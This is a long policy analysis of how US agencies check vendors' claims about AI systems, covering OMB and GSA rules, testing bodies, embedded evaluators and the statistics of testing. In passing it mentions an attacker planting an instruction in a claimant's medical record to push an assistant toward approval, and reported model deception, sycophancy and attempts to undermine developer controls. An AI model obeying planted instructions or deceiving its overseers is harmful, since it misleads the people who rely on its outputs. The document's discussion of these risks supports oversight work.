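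Under the June draft, a contractor might not learn how the government had tested its model until the government was moving to terminate the contract. The contractor could then owe the cost of removing the system. ACT expected companies to raise prices to cover that risk, and small firms without large legal departments to stay away. The Professional Services Council also warned of a disproportionate burden on small businesses and asked for a phased timeline in its *PSC Comments on GSA's Revised Draft GSAR Clause on LLM Data Safeguarding* (2026). The council was friendlier to the draft than most, and in the *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026), Jim Carroll credited GSA with "meaningful improvements".

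**Duties on makers of open-weight models.** GSA proposed that contractors pass some of their duties on to the model's developer, an arrangement known as flowdown. But the publisher of an open-weight model typically offers it "as is" and may never deal with the contractor. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews told GSA that the draft would put the burden on publishers who might never receive government data. Nvidia expected the rule to shut these publishers' models out of government contracts. Palantir, objecting from the contractor's side, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Will listed Microsoft among the companies most concerned about third-party and open-weight models.

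ACT added that contractors cannot audit how someone else trained an open-weight model. It argued that if small developers stopped publishing such models, the country would depend more on a few large, closed ones. That would also leave agencies with fewer models whose weights they can inspect.

### OMB and the vendors disagree about testing

The argument depends on agencies testing for themselves, which OMB wants and some vendors resist. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to drop the government's undisclosed benchmarks and a requirement that contractors supply tools for automated tests. It said companies can't build products to an unknown standard, and many don't have the tools. It preferred widely accepted public benchmarks. If the government did run its own assessments, the alliance wanted reasonable notice and a limit on how often they could happen.

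Public benchmarks fit poorly with the alliance's own emphasis on the contracted use case, since they don't contain the benefits agency's files.

The alliance also said that GSA had ignored OMB's direction to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate. In M-25-22, OMB says only that agencies "may allow" vendor testing when it is most appropriate, and that they must monitor it closely. They must also require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

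ACT took a position between the two. It acknowledged that the government has a reason to hide specific tests, since companies could otherwise build models just to pass them. It asked the government to describe the benchmarks in general terms when the parties sign the contract, and to guarantee that the description wouldn't change. The benefits agency could easily do that. It could tell the vendor that it will count omitted medical findings in closed claims, and state the highest omission rate it will accept, without sharing the files.

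### The factual claims behind the view

Even in OMB's version, where agencies do the testing, the view depends on several claims about models, agencies and the market:

- Querying a system in its intended use reveals the failures that matter there, including rare ones and ones that affect only some groups of people.
- Agencies have the staff, time and test cases to do this well, and their contracts allow it.
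- Vendors' documents are accurate and detailed enough for an impact assessment, and they reach agencies that buy through resellers.
- Agencies retest often enough, or hear about changes soon enough, to catch a system that has got worse.
- Inspection access would seldom expose a serious fault that testing in use had missed.
- Enough vendors would leave the federal market, or raise their prices, to make broader demands for access a bad bargain.

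## The view that agencies are mostly taking vendors' word

Critics of OMB's approach argue that an agency can carry out every minimum practice and still know little beyond what the vendor told it. Vendors decide which tests to run and which results to report. The official who reviews the impact assessment works for the agency and reads mostly the vendor's material. People who lose benefits through an error never see the assessment, so they can't point out its mistakes. Completing the process doesn't verify a vendor's claim if nothing in the process could show that the claim is false.

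Different critics supply different parts of this argument, and most of them were writing about the purchasing rules, not M-25-21.

### Vendors choose the tests

Merve Hickok made the most detailed case against vendor self-evaluation in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). Hickok, who heads the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, was criticizing M-26-04, OMB's December 2025 memorandum on LLMs. OMB tells agencies to request a model, system or data card, but it doesn't set a minimum level of detail, ask where the training data came from, or specify which assessments a vendor should have run. Hickok expects some vendors to give generic answers that agencies will struggle to compare.

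Some published system cards give little detail. According to Hickok, xAI first released its Grok 4 model without a card. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what it had done about them, and the card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias". In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI described the training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers. An agency relying on that card for the data summary in its impact assessment could only repeat this description.

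Cards also report scores on standard benchmarks. Hickok objects that the AI industry wrote many of these tests, and that companies can tune a model to do well on them without making it better at real work. Hickok argues that the government can't leave evaluation to "the very parties who benefit from the results".

A vendor could mislead an agency this way without making a false statement. If the developer of the disability assistant ran a dozen tests and put only the eight best results on the card, every number on it would be correct.

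The company that signs the contract may be unable to verify what it tells the agency about the AI model. *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) gives the example of a small company that sells a document-analysis tool built on Anthropic's Claude. GSA's first draft would have made that company responsible for Anthropic's compliance, which it might have "no practical means to verify". An agency that accepted the small company's assurance would then be relying indirectly on Anthropic's word.

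Defenders of the current rules point out that M-26-04 adds to the earlier purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, without replacing it, so the duty to evaluate independently still applies to new LLM contracts. Hickok acknowledges that duty but complains that OMB didn't repeat it for LLMs, an omission that might confuse a contracting officer but doesn't cancel the duty.

Vendors also take a legal risk if they lie. The False Claims Act lets the government recover triple damages from contractors who defraud it and rewards whistleblowers who report them. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, described the act as a risk for small contractors that vouch for a developer's work. That risk also gives them a reason to certify carefully. The act probably does less to stop a vendor from reporting only its better results.

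The two sides disagree about disclosure. The trade association NetChoice warned in *Comments for the Record Cautioning the GSA Against Onerous AI Procurement Rules* that GSA's clause would expose trade secrets and push leading providers out of the federal market. Hickok argues that a company selling to the public sector shouldn't be able to use trade secrecy to avoid critical assessment, because public services can affect fundamental rights.

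Hickok also writes that LLMs have no mechanism for determining whether something is factual. That claim is too sweeping for current products, which can look up sources and check their own work, but the argument about vendors' evidence doesn't depend on it.

### Contracts that predate the rules

OMB tells agencies to make existing LLM contracts comply with M-26-04 only "to the extent practicable". Hickok calls this a "massive loophole", because the government had already signed up most of the large developers. In September 2025, for example, xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, so that contract would run until about March 2027. The government has also said it doesn't "have guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers" for the models it offers agencies through USAI.gov.

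Grok is Hickok's main example of evidence that the government received and didn't act on. A coalition that included Hickok's group warned OMB that Grok broke the executive order on neutral AI, citing outputs that promoted a "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa and repeated Holocaust-denial talking points. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, Hickok knew of no such repercussions, and the administration was expanding its use of Grok. The coalition's examples don't establish how the version supplied to agencies behaves, and outsiders can't check because the government hasn't published its tests of it.

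The loophole affects only the neutrality and documentation rules in M-26-04. M-25-21's minimum practices apply to high-impact AI whatever the date of the contract. But an agency with an older contract might have no right to the developer's documents, and would then depend more on its own tests.

### The reviewer works for the agency

The independent reviewer of an impact assessment works inside the agency, and the Chief AI Officer sets up the review process. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the official who arranges the review also has the job of promoting AI. These officers are also supposed to mitigate the risks of high-impact uses, but an officer whose superiors want faster adoption has little reason to appoint a difficult reviewer.

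Buying a system also limits what an agency knows about it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in 2024 that because AI is opaque, agencies that use it lose understanding and control of their own processes. It quoted the scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who wrote that agencies usually have no input into the design of the automated systems they buy, and often no knowledge of it. A reviewer at the benefits agency could notice that the section on training data was vague, but couldn't say what was missing.

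OMB's M-25-21 provides some counterweight. It requires the larger agencies to have an AI governance board, chaired by someone at about the rank of deputy secretary, with members from the legal, privacy and civil rights offices. The board must consult outside experts "as needed and appropriate". An inside reviewer also has practical advantages, such as easier access to confidential claim files and to the examiners who use the assistant.

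Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, are more positive about the rules than most critics. Although Sorelle Friedler worked in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10, she and Selbst found the continuity between the memoranda more notable than the changes. Their finding counters the claim that OMB abandoned oversight in 2025, but it doesn't settle whether the reviewer has any evidence that didn't come from the vendor.

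The evidence a reviewer sees probably matters more than who employs the reviewer. An outside auditor who saw only the developer's card would be no better able to check the model than the agency's own staff. An inside reviewer could find many errors with 500 raw summaries and the original files.

### The people affected can't see the assessment

M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish their impact assessments or to tell people that AI contributed to a decision. Friedler and Selbst interpret the removal of the notice and opt-out requirements as a shift away from individual rights and redress. They are cautious about treating every cut as a policy change, because OMB shortened the memorandum by about a third and may have considered some of the old text redundant, but they describe these two cuts as targeted.

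Complaints may not reach the agency either. Under M-26-04, users can report bad LLM outputs through a channel the vendor runs. Hickok points out that the vendor then decides whether to change anything, and that other users may never learn they have the same problem.

The public record has also been patchy. Soon after President Trump returned to office, the government removed its inventory of AI uses from AI.gov. OMB kept the requirement to publish inventories every year, but according to Hickok, the government had published none by the November 2025 deadline. Some agencies had posted theirs by March 2026, but the combined inventory was still incomplete.

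Defenders can point out that OMB still tells agencies to list AI that a third party developed and AI embedded in other software, so the disability assistant should appear in an inventory even if it came as part of a larger product. For high-impact uses, M-25-21 also requires agencies to offer appeals and their own feedback channel, where appropriate. If the assistant left out a report from a claimant's specialist, the claimant could win an appeal without knowing that the assistant existed.

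Winning the appeal corrects only one claim. Unless someone at the agency traces the omission to the assistant and counts similar cases, the error won't affect how anyone judges the system. Publishing the assessment would let lawyers who handle many claims compare its stated error rate with the errors they see. The agency could publish it without releasing its test files, which a vendor might otherwise use for training.

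### When a test can contradict the vendor

The best reply to the critics is that an agency can test the system on its own cases. Suppose the vendor says that the assistant omits an important finding from 2% of summaries, but the benefits agency runs the assistant on its closed claims and finds omissions in 8%. The agency has contradicted the vendor with only query access.

Agencies can therefore verify more than the critics conclude. The critics are closer to right about what OMB requires agencies to verify, because its testing rule also accepts results that the vendor produces. Some vendor statements, such as descriptions of the training data, are also hard to check by querying the model.

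A test also needs a defined standard, as four civil society groups argued in April when they commented on GSA's first draft. *Request for Comment* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Protect Democracy Project, says that nobody can technically define or measure the "ideological neutrality" that GSA wanted. The groups also worried that the draft restricted vendors' own checks too tightly. Its "eyes off" rules limited human review of government data by vendors' staff, who might then fail to notice that a system had got worse.

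CDT, EPIC and EFF filed another joint comment on 3 August, this time with Upturn, a technology policy nonprofit. As EPIC (2026) summarized it, the groups welcomed the revised draft's protections for privacy and government data. They objected that the government could use its own benchmarks to judge compliance with principles it hadn't defined, which would give officials wide discretion to fail a model and end the contract. Developers might then change their models to suit whichever administration is in office.

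These groups usually want more scrutiny of government AI, and their opposition to a government test here is consistent with that. Results from a secret neutrality benchmark could contradict a vendor's claims, but without an agreed meaning of "neutral", nobody could say whether the vendor or the benchmark was wrong. Tillipman likewise wrote that the government "should absolutely test what it purchases", with defined criteria and a process for fixing faults.

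Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that GSA partly accommodated them in the final clause. It cut the list of principles but kept the right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". EFF's Corynne McSherry supported testing for bias but didn't know what that phrase meant.

### Better checks or fewer uses

Most of these critics want agencies to keep using AI but check it better. Hickok's group has proposed that vendors complete impact assessments before a sale, that independent evaluators check vendors' claims, and that the government keep a public register of the systems it buys. Hickok also wants agencies to review every existing LLM contract now, suspend those that don't meet OMB's requirements, and cancel them if the vendor can't fix the problem. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement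 professionals, who all favored robust evaluations. Their support shows some demand among buyers, but it doesn't show that outside evaluators would find more faults.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a group of civil rights organizations asked GSA to require third-party audits of contractors' compliance with civil rights law. The results would go to the agency and, where appropriate, the public. The contractor would arrange the audit. If it could also choose and pay the auditor, much of the conflict of interest that Hickok describes would return.

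The critics mainly want outside evaluators, fuller records of data and training, and publication. None of these proposals requires giving agencies a model's weights.

The civil rights groups still want to rely on vendors for information about a model's limits. They argued that developers are often best placed to know those limits and should be able to rule out unsuitable uses in the contract. Even someone who distrusts vendors' test scores can reasonably accept this, because a company usually goes against its commercial interest when it calls its own product unfit for a job.

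Other demands would remain even if every check worked. The same civil rights groups asked GSA to prohibit discriminatory targeting, mass surveillance and the automated denial of benefits without human review. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), Morgan Plummer and Justin Bullock imagined an agency that profiles disability applicants by their language and tone, then targets those most likely to abandon an appeal. They believe current law would allow it. Testing wouldn't help the applicants, since more accurate predictions would let the agency do more harm.

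EFF has called for transparency in government purchasing, so that no "secret and untested algorithms" decide who keeps a job. Better checks could satisfy that demand. But EFF's *President Trump’s War On “Woke AI” Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare* also opposes using machine learning altogether for predictive policing and other punitive judgments.

A middle position is that agencies shouldn't use a system they can't check. Hickok writes at one point that systems which may affect Americans' rights "should simply not be deployed". Taken literally, that would rule out the disability assistant however well it performed. But the rest of the article calls for assessment and suspension, which suggests a narrower rule that puts the burden of proof on the vendor and the agency. Under that rule, if the assistant's developer refused to describe its training data and the agency had no other way to show that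 the model was suitable, examiners would keep reading the files themselves.

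## The view that specialists should test once for everyone

A third view is that a central body, or outsiders accredited by the government, should test each model once and share the results, leaving each agency to test its own use. Agencies that buy the same model need many of the same answers about it, and few of them could find those answers alone. The benefits agency would still count omitted findings in its 500 closed claims, but specialists with better access would study the underlying model.

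Nobody has built this system in full. The government has a testing center and a shared AI platform, and in late 2026 two developers let outside assessors work on their premises. Most of these arrangements serve purposes other than helping agencies choose products.

### The government's testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in 2024 and later updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security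 Testing*.

No claims office could get this kind of access. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can measure the models' capabilities. That helps with questions about national security, the main subject of the agreements, but it helps less with the disability assistant, because examiners use a version with its safeguards in place. NIST mentioned feedback from a task force of national security experts but did not mention a service for agencies choosing a product.

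NIST has also announced an evaluation of several leading models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Specialists who compare models can look for dangers that a benefits agency might never think to test for. For example, the disability assistant reads documents claimants send in, and someone could plant an instruction in a medical record telling the assistant to recommend approval. But testing whether a model resists planted instructions doesn't measure how often it leaves a diagnosis out of a summary.

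A newer NIST program might come closer to ordinary buyers' needs. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. If developers can't see the data, they can't train on it, which removes one of the main objections to public benchmarks.

### GSA's platform and the shared repository

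GSA runs USAi, a platform where government employees can try models from different developers. When GSA launched it, the agency's Josh Gruenbaum said employees could use it to explore models before deciding what to buy. The platform includes a set of testing tools called the AI Evaluation Suite. USAi was free at first, but GSA plans to charge for it, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

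CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help GSA with testing. GSA said CAISI would help it select and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests "within real federal workflows". The two bodies would also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies, partly so that those agencies don't duplicate each other's work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the two bodies planned tools for measuring performance after deployment.

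This is the closest official policy comes to the third view, though the two bodies mostly promised advice on method. NIST cited the administration's AI Action Plan, under which CAISI is to publish resources so that agencies can "conduct their own evaluations". A good checklist would help the benefits agency design its test of 500 claims, but the agency would still have to find the claims, get senior examiners to mark them up, and read the summaries.

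Results on USAi might not apply to the assistant either, because employees may be trying the model there without the integrator's additions.

OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, requires another shared resource. It gave GSA 200 days, until 20 October 2025, to develop an online repository of information about buying AI, open only to executive branch agencies. Agencies "should" contribute tools and other resources, which may include standard contract clauses and the prices they negotiated.

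Test results could fit under the memo's heading of "other relevant artifacts", but OMB doesn't ask for them. Suppose another agency had already found that the same assistant neglects psychiatric evidence. Posting that finding would save the benefits agency months of work, but the memo doesn't require it. Even if the finding were posted, claimants' lawyers couldn't read it, because the public has no access.

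### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside specialists used to test models mostly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses too much, because some dangers arise while a company is still using the model internally and others depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants assessors to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo does this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

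In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access. Around the same time, companies were also signing a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

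The terms differ in ways that would matter to anyone hoping to use the results:

| Assessor | Subject | Scope and access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what falls into them | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto |
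| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | Agreed scope; OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may talk to freely | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring is planned | METR sets priorities within the run and access agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI can remove confidential material | METR publishes |
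| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the staff and rules on each request for more access | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public material | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI can remove confidential material | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

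The Anthropic terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Most of the other terms come from announcements by the assessors and OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also reserved a right to ask for delays in publication.

All of these assessors depend on the developer for access, and OpenAI limits it fairly tightly. Transluce, a nonprofit, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access were "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's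 internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

The assessors did win the right to disclose the limits on their work. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research will send a team of six to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's freedom to explain the conditions of the work as an essential part of the deal. Apollo can't publish what it learns only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

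### What METR found, and what it could publish

Only the Anthropic arrangement had produced a full public report by early December. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

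They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The main measurement was a benchmark index, which METR estimated had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private reports. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public report in August said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private report gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two. A system card could mislead a federal buyer in the same way, so this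 is good evidence for giving specialists inside access.

The public could not check METR's work. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its assessors found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

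When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the full report or the missing information. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

A federal buyer would probably start in much the same position as that committee, because none of the announced terms gives purchasing agencies a right to see unredacted findings. At OpenAI, the full version of Transluce's report will go to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A large agency has leverage that a foreign legislature lacks, because it can decline to buy, but it would have to ask for the evidence before it signs.

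The benefits agency could still use the public reports in its impact assessment. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests often miss deception, the agency would have a reason to discount the safety scores on the system card. But the reports would not replace the agency's own test, because OMB requires testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes and none of these assessors is studying how a model handles benefit claims.

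### The comparison with FedRAMP

The federal government already has a "test once, use many times" program for cloud computing. Under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, an assessor checks a cloud service against common security requirements. Agencies can then reuse the evidence, though each still decides whether to authorize the service for its own use. A similar program for AI would let the benefits agency look up the disability assistant's model and see that it had passed.

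The comparison works best for questions that have the same answer everywhere. A vendor either encrypts stored data or doesn't, whether the data is disability files or press releases. But the rate at which a model omits medical findings depends on the files, the prompt and the software around the model, so a certificate based on tests with one agency's documents could be badly wrong for another's.

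FedRAMP also has written requirements to test against, but for some AI risks nobody has agreed on any. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, where methods are least settled. A central tester could more easily write a standard for resistance to planted instructions, since it can plant a thousand of them and count how many the model obeys.

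Another difference is access to evidence. Agencies considering a cloud service can request its FedRAMP security package, including nonpublic material. A version for AI would need a similar confidential channel. Without one, agencies would rely on the assessor's conclusion much as they now rely on the vendor's.

Shared testing also requires a way to decide who qualifies as an assessor. FedRAMP does this through accreditation. Accreditation for AI assessors could start from AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce plans to use to document its working conditions. But AEF-1 covers the conditions assessors work under, so an assessor could meet it and still run a poor test.

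### Whether a general test predicts behavior in one office

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told a conference in October that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. A weaker model with better software could outperform a stronger one, as EconoTimes reported.

The disability assistant could fail in this way. Suppose the integrator's search component selects which pages of a claimant's file go to the model, but skips handwritten notes. The model never receives the notes, so its summary omits them. CAISI could test the model at length and still miss this fault, because the fault is in the search component.

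Supporters of central testing can fairly answer that they never proposed to skip the agency's own test, but keeping that test means central testing saves less work. An agency that has nobody to mark up old claims would still need someone to do it. Central testing would save work mostly on security and other general properties of the model, and on the parts of the impact assessment that describe the model and its data, if the testers could see that data and were free to describe it.

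An agency can rely more on a bad laboratory result than on a good one. The benefits agency has a strong reason to avoid a model that obeys planted instructions in a laboratory, or at least to demand extra safeguards. But if the model resists them, the agency still has to find out whether the finished assistant does too.

### Pressure on the tester

A central tester that bends to pressure would mislead every agency that relied on it, and CAISI's recent history gives reason to worry about this. As of November 2026, its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That article uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the center's new name. The "tiny" center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center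 for AI safety* (2026).

Reporting to the White House doesn't prove that anyone changed a result, but if the center no longer publishes, outsiders can't look for signs that someone did. The White House has also been slow to publish its own criteria. It finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. An agency that received a pass or fail under a secret framework would have trouble explaining what the result meant.

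Commercial pressure is a separate problem. CAISI is supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in government as well as its examiner, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. A developer that disliked CAISI's findings might give it less early access to models.

Agencies that use private assessors depend on those assessors instead. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks those ties would probably disqualify many of them under the rules for financial auditors.

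METR's conduct since then weakens the argument a little. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that disagreement while its staff depended on Anthropic for access. The terms had also improved since an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have vetoed, though it made no redactions.

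Gyges's point about authority still holds, because a company can withdraw what it offers voluntarily. By 15 December, Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public funding and a legal right of access would help, although the AP's account of CAISI suggests a public body needs protection too. Several testers who publish their methods would be harder to pressure than one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", and the same caution applies to a tester's verdict.

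### Results that go out of date

METR's review of the July models appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. Apollo's work at OpenAI will take four months, including the reports. Developers release and adjust models faster than that, so an agency could easily buy a newer model than the one in the latest report. CAISI's tests before release can also become outdated, because the developer may still change the model or its safeguards before agencies get it.

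A central tester could partly solve this by keeping its test questions and rerunning them after every update. It could then warn every agency that uses the model, which would be far cheaper than having each agency discover the change itself. CAISI's agreements already allow assessment after release. For the warnings to be useful, developers would have to tell the tester about changes, and the tester would have to label each result with the exact version it tested.

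The agency would also need to know which version of the model it is using, because an integrator may keep an older model in its product for months after the developer replaces it, or add fine-tuning that the central tester never tested. Before relying on a published result, the benefits agency would have to ask its reseller which version the assistant uses, and ask again whenever the product changes.

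## What an agency can learn from a model it can only query

The three views disagree partly on the technical question of how much a buyer can learn about a model through queries alone. Queries work well for measuring how often a model makes mistakes on the agency's own kind of case, but badly for finding out what it was trained on, why it produced a particular output, or how it will handle untested inputs.

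### What queries can measure

By counting omitted findings in closed claims, the benefits agency can calculate the disability assistant's error rate, overall and for each group of claimants. Staff can run other useful checks without knowing the correct outcomes. They could submit the same 100 files five times each and count how many get more than one suggested outcome. If the assistant suggests both approval and denial for an identical file, it is unreliable whichever suggestion was right. Staff could also change only the claimant's first name and see whether the suggestion changes.

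*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access. Outputs are concrete evidence of how the particular system under audit would behave in practice. An auditor can also test situations that haven't come up yet. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than query access.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the agency runs 300 randomly chosen closed claims through the assistant and finds no serious error, meaning an omission that could have changed the decision. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the assistant makes a serious error in a share *p* of all claims, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

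(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If an agency tests a model and finds no serious errors, it can use the rule of three to estimate the upper limit on the error rate, at about 95% confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of cases tested. After 300 cases without a serious error, the limit is 1%, so an office that decides 50,000 claims a year could still make about 500 serious errors annually. To rule out error rates above 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

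It is much easier to show that a system is worse than promised. If the agency finds omissions in 40 of 500 summaries, or 8%, the true rate is probably between 6% and 11%, so a vendor's promise of 2% is almost certainly wrong for the claims the agency handles.

Comparing two groups takes far more cases. Suppose the assistant omits an important finding for 5% of claimants in one group and 7% in another. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group:

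*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the groups didn't differ, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the test would catch a real difference of this size four times in five. With rates of 5% and 7%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

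The agency would therefore need about 4,400 labeled claims in total. If it had only 500, split evenly between the groups, it would detect this difference about 15% of the time. It would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 12%, but finding no significant difference would not show that the assistant treats the groups equally.

Labeling the cases takes much more work than running the queries. A senior examiner has to read a file of several hundred pages and list the findings that matter. Examiners won't always agree on what matters, so a careful agency would have two people read at least some of the files. Someone then has to compare each summary with the list. At two hours per file, 4,400 files would take 8,800 hours, or more than four years of one person's full-time work. The agency can't use the original decision as the answer key, because the first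 examiner may have missed the same finding that the assistant did. For a small group of claimants, the agency may not have 2,200 closed claims.

The agency can save some of this work by reusing files with a different claimant's name, because the medical findings stay the same and one answer key works for both versions. If the new name caused an omission in 3% of files and prevented one in 1%, the agency could detect the effect with about 780 files, at the same significance level and power. But this test only detects reactions to names, so it would miss an assistant that does worse for a group because more of that group's records are handwritten.

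### Studies of how much access auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on queries alone. It surveys existing techniques and reports no new experiment. A model can receive so many different inputs, the paper argues, that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they will miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger.

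An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model most toward failure, instead of trying changes at random. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether harmful abilities the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results, which help them trace a problem to its source. Much of their argument concerns worst-case behavior, which matters less to a claims office than the everyday error rate.

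In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access by training neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. For each task, they varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was.

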